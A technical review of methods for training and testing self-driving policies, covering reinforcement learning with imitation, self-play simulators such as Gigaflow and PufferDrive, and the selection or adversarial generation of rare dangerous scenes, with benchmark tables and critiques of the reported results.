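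| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Route distance, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Combination | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1 percent of scenes, the combination failed 38 percent less often than closed-loop imitation and 55 percent less often than plain cloning. When Lu and colleagues trained on much less data, only the hardest 1 percent (about 40,000 segments), cloning failed in 7.66 percent of the hardest test scenes and the combination in 3.61 percent.

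The advantage disappears in ordinary driving. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combination. The difference of 0.36 percentage points is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be chance, but the study gives no reason to prefer the combination for everyday scenes. (The "all scenes" column uses a separate set of recordings, which may be why some methods fail more often there than on the hardest half.)

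The combination also covered only 87.6 percent of the human's distance, as expected, since its reward ignored progress. Driving less may explain part of its safety, but not all of it, because reinforcement learning alone was even slower and failed more often. In a further test, adding a small reward for progress made the car cover clearly more distance with little loss of safety, while a large reward made its driving worse.

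Slow driving can also cause false collisions in the log replay that Lu and colleagues used. If the human drove at 30 mph, a car that covered 12.4 percent less distance would be nearly 17 metres further back after ten seconds, and a replayed car that had followed the human at 15 metres would drive into it.

Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combination and 40 of closed-loop imitation by cause:

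| Cause | Combination | Closed-loop imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Collided after entering another lane | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by replayed traffic that could not react | 15 | 6 |

If real drivers would have avoided every collision in the last row, and if the samples are typical of the hardest 1 percent, the failure rates on the hardest 1 percent would fall to about 1.6 percent for the combination and 3.6 percent for closed-loop imitation. The combination's advantage would then be 55 percent instead of 38 percent. Both assumptions are generous, because some of those followers would also have hit a car that slowed unexpectedly on a real road. The seven collisions after entering another lane are harder to excuse. The reward does not penalize leaving the lane,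 so a policy can gain distance from one car by moving into the path of another.

### Choosing among human-like paths

Reinforcement learning can also train a system to choose among the paths that the cloned policy proposes, leaving that policy unchanged. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system from the self-driving company Nuro. One critic estimates how much progress each path will bring, and another estimates how risky it is. The system chooses among the paths below a risk limit based on their estimated progress. If every path is above the limit, a separate recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk.

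For example, suppose the risk limit is 0.1 and the risks are 0.6 for keeping speed, 0.3 for swerving and 0.05 for braking. The system brakes, even if it makes little progress, because only braking is within the limit. If progress and risk were combined in a single reward, a large enough gain in progress could outweigh the risk.

Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's public recordings. CIMRL collided in 16.8 percent of runs, compared with 41.3 percent for the cloned model, but it left the road more often, in 21.7 percent of runs compared with 14.2 percent. They explain that small errors in the car's heading rotate the cloned model's target points off the road, which leaves no good option for a system that only chooses among proposals. A system trained by reinforcement learning to set the controls directly collided in 18.0 percent of runs, so choosing among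 human-like paths reduced collisions only slightly further in this test.

Nuro's own test used 30,000 difficult scenes. The scores seem to be relative to cloning, which gets exactly 100 for both collisions and getting stuck. CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. When the developers added backup plans from hand-written rules, the score for getting stuck fell to 17, but the collision score rose to 88. Nuro later ran such policies on public roads, but the paper includes no collision or intervention figures from those drives.

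### Practice with camera images

Unlike the Waymo and Nuro policies, the policy in *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had to interpret camera images. The researchers, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, trained it using streets rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each as a separate scene. They used 3,968 scenes for training and 337 for testing.

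The policy first learned to recognise lanes and road users, then to drive by imitation, and finally practised in the rebuilt streets. Every half second it chose one action for steering and one for speed. It received a penalty for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, or straying too far from the human driver's path or heading. Each of these events ended the run, because the rebuilt images usually become unreliable afterwards.

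Gao and colleagues mixed reinforcement learning steps with imitation steps in different proportions. All the versions below had learned by imitation before this stage.

| Reinforcement steps : imitation steps | Collisions in test scenes | Distance from human path, compared with imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | – |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | +45% |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | +15% |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | +8% |
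| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | +36% |

The best mixture collided in about 30 of the 337 scenes, compared with 77 for imitation only. Gao and colleagues claim a collision rate three times lower than that of earlier imitation methods, which collided in 27 to 34 percent of the scenes. Their own imitation-only version is a fairer baseline, and against it the rate is 2.6 times lower. They also compared the mixtures on the same 337 scenes they used for the final result, so the best figure probably understates the collision rate somewhat.

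Rewards alone did not achieve this. Gao and colleagues added direct hints about which way to change the action. If the car hit something ahead, training made all the slower speeds more likely, and if it hit a fixed object on the left, training made steering to the right more likely. Without these hints, the policy collided in 24.9 percent of the scenes, no better than with imitation alone. With the hints but without PPO, it collided in 18.7 percent. On its own, a penalty at the end of a run seems to have been too weak a signal for a policy with camera input, at least with this amount of practice.

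One of the hints could be harmful on a real road. If another road user hits the car from behind, training makes acceleration more likely. The other traffic in these scenes repeats its recorded movements and cannot react to the car, so the policy may learn to speed up in response to collisions that happen only because of the replay. The published collision rates do not separate these false collisions from those the policy caused.

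### Results from 2026

*AlpaGym* makes this kind of training available to teams that have not built their own system. It supports Alpamayo 1.5, a model with 10 billion adjustable weights. It also addresses the main weakness of *RAD* with a learned traffic model, announced in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, that lets other road users react to the car. But neither the announcement nor the guide to the software gives a collision rate before and after training, so they offer no evidence of the method's effect. A competition that NVIDIA runs in the same simulator should allow fairer comparisons. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, the organisers run each entry on scenes that the developers have not seen.

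*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports AlpaSim results from before and after reinforcement learning. The training halved the share of runs in which the model left the road, from 24 to 12 percent. Its score for incidents the car caused, where higher is better, rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.45, even though the two models had the same rate of close encounters that were their own fault. Training used the scoring rules of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded scenes, so practising for the same test does not fully explain the improvement in AlpaSim.

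Companies that train in world models have published less. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* tested a policy in 1,000 generated scenes and attributes the policy's lower collision rate to adjusting its speed earlier as a situation changes. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that the developers' test drivers noticed better driving after such training, but gives no measurements from the road. These impressions are weak evidence about collisions, which are too rare for a test driver to notice a change in their rate.

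### The cost of practice and an alternative

Trial-and-error training with camera images is still done on a small scale. *OPTED* (2026) argues that nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning on end-to-end models at the scale needed to drive better than humans. Its method first uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy on map data, in a simulator that draws no images. The teacher then supplies the right actions while the camera policy drives in a simulator with images. This is similar to GM's approach with Boxworld and has the same risk that the teacher may use information the cameras don't show.

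Developers can also use rebuilt streets without reinforcement learning. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, placed a vehicle in rebuilt streets, with a pedestrian hidden behind it. A program with hand-written rules drove through each scene, and existing driving models learned to copy it. After each of five rounds, the researchers generated more scenes of the kind the model still failed in.

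In open-loop tests on new scenes, the model ReCogDrive's rate of collision-free plans rose from 39.0 to 76.5 percent. A version whose training omitted matching scenes with no pedestrian reached 94.4 percent, but only because it braked everywhere. A reinforcement learning system with a large collision penalty and little reward for progress can also learn to brake everywhere.

Luo and colleagues then put ReCogDrive in a full-size car without further training on real roads. The original model got past the hidden pedestrian safely in one of five attempts, and the retrained model in four of five. With so few runs the difference could be luck, but the reinforcement learning studies above include no direct comparison on a real car. In their simulated tests, Luo and colleagues found that the models had learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, but their braking after the pedestrian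 appeared was still limited.

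## Self-play between simulated drivers

In most of the simulations described so far, the other road users repeated their recorded movements or followed written rules. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars. When one car brakes, the copy behind it can brake in response, unlike a car that repeats a recording. The policy also learns from the experience of every car in the scene, and the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

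### Why driving differs from chess

Self-play is best known from board games. A chess program plays against a copy of itself, earns +1 for a win and gradually favours the moves that led to wins. It needs no human games, because one player's gain is the other's loss. If no copy can find a way to beat the program, a human with unusual habits will not easily find one either.

Drivers have separate goals but must also cooperate, which they do through shared conventions. When two cars meet on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. The reward is the same for either convention, so a simulated driver trained with copies of itself may settle on the left. The copies would then pass each other safely but collide with human drivers who keep right.

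In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. A developer can write driving conventions into the reward or have the policy learn them from recordings of human driving.

### How Gigaflow trains

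*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator that uses a reward to train simulated drivers. It places up to 150 road users at random points on a map and gives each one a destination, often with waypoints. The maps are eight synthetic towns from CARLA with 136 kilometres of lanes, which the software stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants.

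A single network with about 3 million adjustable weights controls every simulated driver. It receives the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users, but not where they are going. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses one of 12 changes to the car's acceleration and sideways motion.

One machine with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 of these worlds at once. The simulated drivers together cover 7.2 million kilometres each hour, so a full training run of 1.6 billion kilometres takes under ten days. The researchers estimate that this costs less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run. Human drivers would have about 1,900 police-reported crashes over 1.6 billion kilometres at the American average rate.

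If all the copies drove alike, the policy would learn to expect only its own habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore give each simulated driver its own reward weights, drawn at random at the start of a run. The collision penalty, for example, is

penalty = −(α + 0.1 · v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. The table applies the reward to two invented drivers whose weights fall within the published ranges.

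| Event | Cautious driver | Reckless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint | +1 | +1 |
| Collides at 10 m/s | −4 | −1.1 |
| Leaves the road | −3 | −0.1 |
| Crosses the line at a red light | −1 | −0.05 |

The reckless driver's penalty for running a red light is so small that running it can increase the driver's total reward. The network receives the reward weights of the car it is driving, so it can drive in either style, but it never receives the weights of other cars. A cautious driver therefore cannot tell whether an approaching car will stop and has to learn to allow for both possibilities. After training, the developer sets the weights to the cautious end of their range.

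Up to 5 percent of the simulated drivers occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. The other drivers have to cope with these mistakes, but the software leaves the faulty drivers' own experience out of the policy's training.

Even a cautious simulated driver can learn to run red lights if the wait is long enough, because later rewards count for less. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a ten-second wait reduces the value of reaching the next waypoint by about 3 percent, and a one-minute wait reduces it by 18 percent. The researchers limited red lights to ten seconds in training and report that the policy still waits at much longer red lights.

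### Keeping the informative moments

A half-trained policy learns little from most driving. On an empty, straight road, the critic's estimate of future reward is nearly always right. The advantage, which is the difference between how an action turned out and the critic's estimate, is then close to zero, so the policy barely changes.

Gigaflow discards these moments instead of training on them. It keeps a running average of the largest advantage and drops every moment whose advantage, positive or negative, is smaller in size than 1 percent of that average. If the average is 2, for example, it drops moments with advantages between −0.02 and +0.02. This filter removes about 80 percent of the data and raises the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. It also leads to a better policy. In a shorter training run without the filter, the policy failed to reach up to 5 percent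 of its goals in time.

Simulated drivers need more practice to learn the harder manoeuvres. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million steps, the simulated drivers leave their lanes and crash. After a billion, they avoid each other but cannot merge across several lanes, and after 10 billion they sometimes can. They all get through reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres.

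### What the Gigaflow results show

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three sets of benchmarks without any further training.

| Test | Measure | Best earlier result | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | Driving score | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA Longest6 | Driving score | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | Overall score | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Runs with a collision | 4.59% | 0.43% |

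This is a strong result for a policy trained without recordings of human drivers or maps of real cities. The maps and starting positions in nuPlan and Waymax come from real recordings, but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, so the researchers' description of the tests as driving among human drivers is only partly true. The tests show only that the policy can handle unfamiliar simulated drivers.

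The researchers watched all 187 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In 42 percent of the collisions, the car already overlapped another road user when the scene began. The researchers were judging their own system, but the low figure is plausible because the recorded human drivers also "collide" in 0.61 percent of the scenes by the same measure.

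Gigaflow's best-known figure comes from a separate test in which the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. An incident was any contact or any departure from the road, which is stricter than the American figure the researchers cite for comparison, one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. In every other way the test was easier than a real road:

- All 50 drivers in each world used the same policy, with the weights set for caution.
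- The cars moved exactly as commanded, without the random disturbances used in training.
- The policy received exact positions, and the software made each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on every side, which added a safety margin.
- The streets came from the training environment, with regular traffic lights.
- Every vehicle was at least 2 metres long, so no one was on foot.

The figure measures how well copies of one careful driver share the road. Copies that had all learned to drive on the wrong side could score equally well. The figure doesn't measure how the policy copes when a camera misses a cyclist or a person breaks a convention. In training, Gigaflow's "pedestrians" are road users as small as 0.8 metres square that steer like cars, so the policy has never trained with anything that can stop instantly or step sideways. The researchers write that they would need methods for transferring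 the policy to the real world before making any claims about driving there.

### The attempt in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use self-play for a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used the open-source simulator PufferDrive to follow Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The model that drove better, a transformer, practised for 57 simulated years, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

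The table compares this model with Gigaflow on the CARLA testing routes. Violations and collisions are per kilometre.

| Measure | Tartu transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 84% | 97% |
| Infraction multiplier (1 means no infractions) | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Red lights run | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop signs ignored | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.02 | 0.07 |
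| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The low score comes mostly from broken traffic rules. The Tartu model hit other vehicles no more often than Gigaflow did on these routes, and its record across all three CARLA benchmarks was broadly similar. Some of its collisions with fixed objects happened because the researchers had left things like light poles out of the policy's observations.

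Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84 percent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator penalizes a car only for touching the line during a red light, while CARLA also penalizes a car that has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. The researchers hypothesize that this mismatch explains the violations, which fits what they saw.

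The other 16 percent, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. In the training simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection. The policy had learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and cross on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalizing cars for driving through the intersection itself while the light is red. They cannot explain why Gigaflow, whose reward they believe is very similar, ran almost no red lights.

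Stop sign violations had a simpler cause. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the reward didn't require a full stop. In 62 percent of the 117 violations, the car had no one to yield to. In 24 percent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14 percent were dangerous.

### Conventions that did not emerge

Sisask and colleagues also tested whether the policy had learned human driving conventions without being rewarded for them. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both cars and had no collisions, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the rule. When the researchers hid the side road's yield line, the outcome changed in only one scene. The policy had learned its own way to decide who goes first,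 which works only if the other driver uses it too.

The car had a similar problem with pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 percent of the tests. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14 percent, drove across ahead of the pedestrian in 15 percent and passed behind in 71 percent. Pedestrians in the training simulator never turn back, so passing close behind them is safe there.

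Training produced some of what the researchers hoped for. In 128 scenes that began with the car in the wrong lane for its turn, the car failed to change lanes only once. The random reward weights also produced the intended mixture of drivers. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) took part in 49 percent of the collisions late in training, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include such a driver. These drivers give the careful ones regular practice with others who barely try to avoid a crash.

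### A penalty for driving unlike people

Writing a reward for every driving convention is slow, and some conventions are hard to define. The Tartu team, for example, has not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. Cornelisse and colleagues instead get the conventions from a small amount of human driving data, in a method they call spiced self-play.

They first use behaviour cloning to train a policy, the anchor, on as little as 30 minutes of recordings, or about 200 scenes of nine seconds. They then freeze it and train a new policy from scratch by self-play. The reward is only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To the usual training loss they add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

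penalty = λ · Σ τ(a | o) · ln [τ(a | o) / π(a | o)]

Here τ(a | o) is the anchor's probability of action a after observation o, and π(a | o) is the new policy's probability of the same action. The sum runs over all actions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that, at a narrow gap in traffic, the anchor gives probabilities of 0.7 to braking, 0.25 to keeping speed and 0.05 to accelerating. A policy that has learned to rush through might give them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The sum is then 0.7 · ln 7 + 0.25 · ln 0.83 + 0.05 · ln 0.083, or about 1.19. For a policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.03. Training preserves the rushing only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

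The software calculates the penalty in the situations that the new policy gets into, as DAgger does with its labels. But the anchor was trained on only half an hour of driving and is often wrong in unusual situations. The reward from self-play has to correct for these errors, and the finished policies drive much better than their anchors.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes from Waymo's public recordings, with all other road users in log replay.

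| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled the share of runs in which the car left the road, so the share of fully successful runs hardly changed. A likely reason is that the anchor had few examples of drivers correcting their path near the road edge. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what is beside the road, which the simulator doesn't model. With 3 or 30 hours of recordings, the overall gain is clearer but still small.

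The policy did drive more like a human in other ways. It kept longer gaps, cut in less, and took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for pure self-play, which tends to rush because of discounting. Its crashes also seem to have been milder. The share with a change in speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, was 2.0 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for pure self-play. The exact size of the improvement is doubtful because the severity figures for pure self-play are not quite consistent. The reported shares imply an average change in speed of at least 2.4 metres per second, but the paper gives 2.1.

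An imitation model trained on the entire data set, 52 days of driving, had at-fault collisions in 1.6 percent of the scenes, which supports the claim that self-play makes much better use of human data. But log replay is a poor test of self-play. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy directly against replayed traffic, its at-fault rate in the same kind of test was 0.2 to 0.3 percent, lower than any rate in the table. When that policy drove among copies of itself, the rate was 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The best policy for replayed traffic, which cannot react, is therefore not the best when other cars do react. Neither test includes a person. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the spiced policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent.

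An earlier method, SPACeR (2025), used the same kind of penalty with a much larger anchor trained on all 500,000 Waymo scenes. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this slowed practice so much that SPACeR's policies trained for 1 billion steps, compared with 20 billion for their own policies. SPACeR also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the anchor's.

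### How much self-play itself contributes

Gigaflow combines self-play with an enormous amount of practice, so its results don't show which of the two matters more. A system from the car maker Xiaomi offers some evidence. In *DriveZero* (2026), Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning in nearly a million scenes from nuPlan, with 196,608 worlds running in parallel on 96 processors. In the standard version, the policy controls only one car. The other vehicles replay recordings or follow written rules, and a few of the vehicles ahead brake hard without warning.

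This policy, trained without self-play or imitating human drivers, scored 94.25 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8. The comparison favours Xiaomi, because its policy was trained on scenes from the same data set as the test and Gigaflow was not. Still, the result shows that a policy can reach a top score without self-play.

The researchers also tried letting the policy control some of the surrounding cars, and reported a small benefit on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark, where the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so a policy does not score better for handling more natural behaviour. This explanation is convenient, but the developers acted on it by using self-play to train the policy for the small fleet they have tested in real traffic. They think rule-based and replayed cars do not respond as real drivers do. Their account of the road tests describes a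 demonstration on a crowded city street but does not give the distance driven or the number of interventions. The case for self-play on real roads therefore still rests on an argument about how traffic reacts, and no published comparison of crash rates supports it.

### From boxes to cameras

All the policies above receive a list of positions, which a real car has to obtain from its sensors. Xiaomi's test cars use separate perception software for this. GM and *OPTED* instead use such a policy to teach a second one that works from camera images.

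*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes Gigapixel, an extension of PufferDrive that draws the simulated world from each driver's viewpoint. Cars and pedestrians appear as plain blocks, lane markings as strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The images are crude, but one processor can simulate 50,000 driver steps a second.

Even at that speed, the researchers considered reinforcement learning from images too expensive for a large network. They train in three stages instead:

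1. A small teacher policy learns from exact positions by self-play, with random reward weights as in Gigaflow.
2. A camera policy, the student, drives every car in the simplified images. At each situation it reaches, the software starts a copy of the simulation, lets the teacher drive on from there and trains the student to plan the teacher's path.
3. The researchers keep the student's planning part fixed and retrain only its perception on pairs of real and simplified images, so that a real street produces the same internal description as its block version.

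On HUGSIM, a simulator of streets rebuilt from recordings, the student scored 38.5 on average. The same network trained on human paths scored 35.7, or 38.1 with additional simulated data. On the most extreme scenes, however, the self-play version scored 21.6 and the human-trained one 32.5. This is disappointing because self-play is supposed to help most in difficult encounters.

*DriveZero* also has a camera version, which learned from the standard Xiaomi policy and therefore without self-play. It scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, slightly more than Gigapixel. The two systems use different perception networks, so this small difference is weak evidence for or against self-play. With additional simulated data, the camera version scored 46.6.

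### Trucks

Trucks are harder for these simulators than cars. Gigaflow includes "trucks" by varying the size of its vehicles, but the longest is 7 metres. In tests, the software represents a truck with a trailer as two separate boxes. This may be enough for a car that has to avoid the truck, but it doesn't teach a policy to drive one, because a trailer swings inside the cab's path in a turn and can hit a cyclist the cab has already passed.

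Some Gigapixel researchers work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, but their HUGSIM results come from streets recorded by cars. A truck version would need to model the trailer's movement and the longer braking distance of a loaded truck. The simulated drivers around the truck would also have to learn to leave room when it swings wide before a turn.

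## Finding and creating rare dangerous situations

Gigaflow discards about 80 percent of its simulated moments because they would barely change the policy. Recordings of real driving also contain many moments that would teach a policy little. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) inspected a random sample of Waymo's recordings. In about half of them, the self-driving car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

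Developers therefore look for ways to expose a policy to more dangerous situations per mile. They can select difficult recordings, alter harmless ones until they become dangerous, remove uneventful moments, or reconstruct crashes that other people have had.

### Why ordinary miles teach so little

Uneventful driving also adds noise to training. Suppose that each critical moment pushes one of the network's weights by 1 in the right direction, and that every moment also adds a random push with a typical size of 1. In a million moments, of which 1,000 are critical, the useful pushes add up to 1,000. The random pushes partly cancel out, but their total is typically √1,000,000, or 1,000, so the noise is as large as the signal. If the developer trains only on the 1,000 critical moments, the useful total is still 1,000, but the noise falls to about 32. Getting an equally clear signal from unselected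 driving would take about a billion moments.

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) prove a general version of this result. They assume that the noise is equally strong in critical and ordinary moments, which they consider realistic early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

According to Liu and Feng, a training set must include both crashes and near misses, so that the policy learns from actions that failed and actions that worked. Even a recording of a crash may be uneventful until the last few seconds.

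Near misses are also hard to learn from because a small change in the situation can require a completely different action. Suppose a car needs 3.5 seconds to turn left across a road, and an oncoming car is 40 metres away. At 10 metres per second, the oncoming car arrives after 4 seconds, which leaves just enough time to turn. At 12 metres per second, it arrives after 3.3 seconds, so the turning car must wait. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it may pull out halfway, which is worse than either turning or waiting. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, conclude that training has to cover such states individually. Their system avoids some of this work by imitating a timid driver and an aggressive driver separately and using reinforcement learning to switch between them.

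### Picking out the difficult recordings

Waymo regularly tests new planning software in simulations of recorded situations. People then review the runs and label collisions and near misses that were the software's fault. Bronstein and colleagues used these existing labels to train a classifier that predicts how difficult a recording is.

The classifier takes two top-down pictures of a ten-second recording, one showing the car's path and the other showing the road and everyone else's paths. One network turns the pictures into a list of numbers, and a second, smaller network turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier learned from 5,600 recordings in which some version of the software had a collision or near miss and 80,000 with neither. The collisions and near misses came from several versions of the software in different areas, so the score should depend more on the situation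 than on the weaknesses of any one version.

Failures made up about 6.5 percent of these examples, far more than in Waymo's simulations as a whole, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the uneventful runs. The score is therefore useful only for ranking recordings, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50 percent chance of a collision.

The researchers ranked more than 5 million recordings, divided them into ten equal groups and trained the same policy on different selections. They trained it with a mix of behaviour cloning and closed-loop imitation. The table gives its results on 20,000 randomly chosen test recordings. A run failed if the car hit something, left the road or left its route.

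| Training recordings | Collisions | Left the route | Any failure | Distance, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed mixture, mostly hard | 1.17% | 1.35% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift towards hard | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

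The gradual shift gave the lowest overall failure rate in this table. It begins with equal shares of all ten groups and ends with about a third of the examples from the hardest group and 1 percent from the easiest. Bronstein and colleagues report that prioritising difficult recordings cut collisions by 15 percent and route failures by 14 percent. The drop in collisions is fairly convincing, since it appeared with all three selections that favoured hard recordings. The drop in route failures could easily be due to chance, because the results varied by about that much between training runs.

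Training on a random tenth of the recordings worked as well as training on all of them, which the researchers take as evidence that adding ordinary driving helps little. But every version trained for the same number of steps, so the larger set didn't get the extra training time it may have needed to produce better results. Waymo's later scaling study found steady gains when computing increased along with the data.

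Lu and colleagues also used this classifier to choose scenes for BC-SAC, but it can only rank scenes the fleet has recorded. If the recordings never show someone stepping out from behind a van, the classifier can't provide that scene.

### Making a harmless scene dangerous

Adversarial generation turns an uneventful recorded scene into a collision. The developer lets the policy drive through the scene in simulation, and software searches for a small, believable change to another road user's path that would make the policy crash. World models can supply camera images for the altered scene.

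The search must limit how strangely people may behave, because a driver who aims at the self-driving car can nearly always hit it. *CAT* (Zhang and Li, 2023) does this by multiplying the outputs of ordinary traffic prediction models. The table below gives an invented example for a car in the next lane.

| Path of the other car | How likely a driver is to take it | Chance that it hits the policy's car | Product |
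|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts in gently | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |

The sharp cut-in has the highest product, so the policy practises against it first. Once the policy learns to brake in time, the chance of a collision might fall from 0.60 to 0.20. This lowers the product to 0.0020, which is below that of the gentle cut-in, so the policy practises against the gentle cut-in next. Choosing scenes this way keeps training focused on the policy's current weaknesses.

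Zhang and Li tested the method in the MetaDrive simulator on hundreds of scenes from real recordings. On scenes kept out of training, the resulting policy drove more safely in both the altered and original versions. The result on the original scenes matters because a policy that learns to handle attackers could get worse at ordinary traffic. This result doesn't rule out that the policy became slower.

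Some generated collisions are useless for training because no driver could have avoided them. Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of the self-driving car, travelling 10 metres per second more slowly. To avoid a collision by braking alone, the self-driving car must slow at 10² / (2 × 5), or 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most tyres can manage even on a dry road. With a gap of 10 metres, it would need to slow at only 5 metres per second squared. If the scene with the 5-metre gap stays in the training set, every way of braking ends in the same penalty, and the policy can reduce the penalty only by driving more timidly before the other car cuts in.

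*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) describes a way to filter out simulated collisions that appear unavoidable. After finding a collision, the software keeps the other road users on the paths that led to it and searches for a realistic path that would have let the car controlled by the driving policy avoid the crash. If the search fails, the software discards the scene. The paper's example of a discarded scene is one in which several vehicles squeeze the car at once.

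The filter probably accepts some situations that a real driver could not escape. The search for an escape uses the other car's whole path, including its future movements, so the escaping car can start steering before the cut-in begins. A real driver would have to see the other car move first. A stricter filter would hold the escaping car to its original path until the danger became visible.

Developers can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning. In *ScenePilot* (2026), a policy trained with PPO creates dangerous encounters in eight types of scene, with 50,000 training steps in each. The same runs train a second network to estimate the risk to the car at every moment. Even with an attacker in the scene, collisions were so rare that the developers added a training signal that grows as the distance to the other road user shrinks. Waymo's graded collision reward serves the same purpose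 in training the car itself.

### Skipping the uneventful moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*), trained the traffic around a self-driving car to measure how often the car crashes. Their method does not train the car itself. They expect the near misses it produces to be useful for training the car too, but left that for a future study.

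The method trains only on critical moments, when something the surrounding drivers could do at that point would change the car's chance of crashing. In practice, the software identifies these moments using a rough estimate of the crash risk over about the next second. It deletes all other moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones as if they were consecutive.

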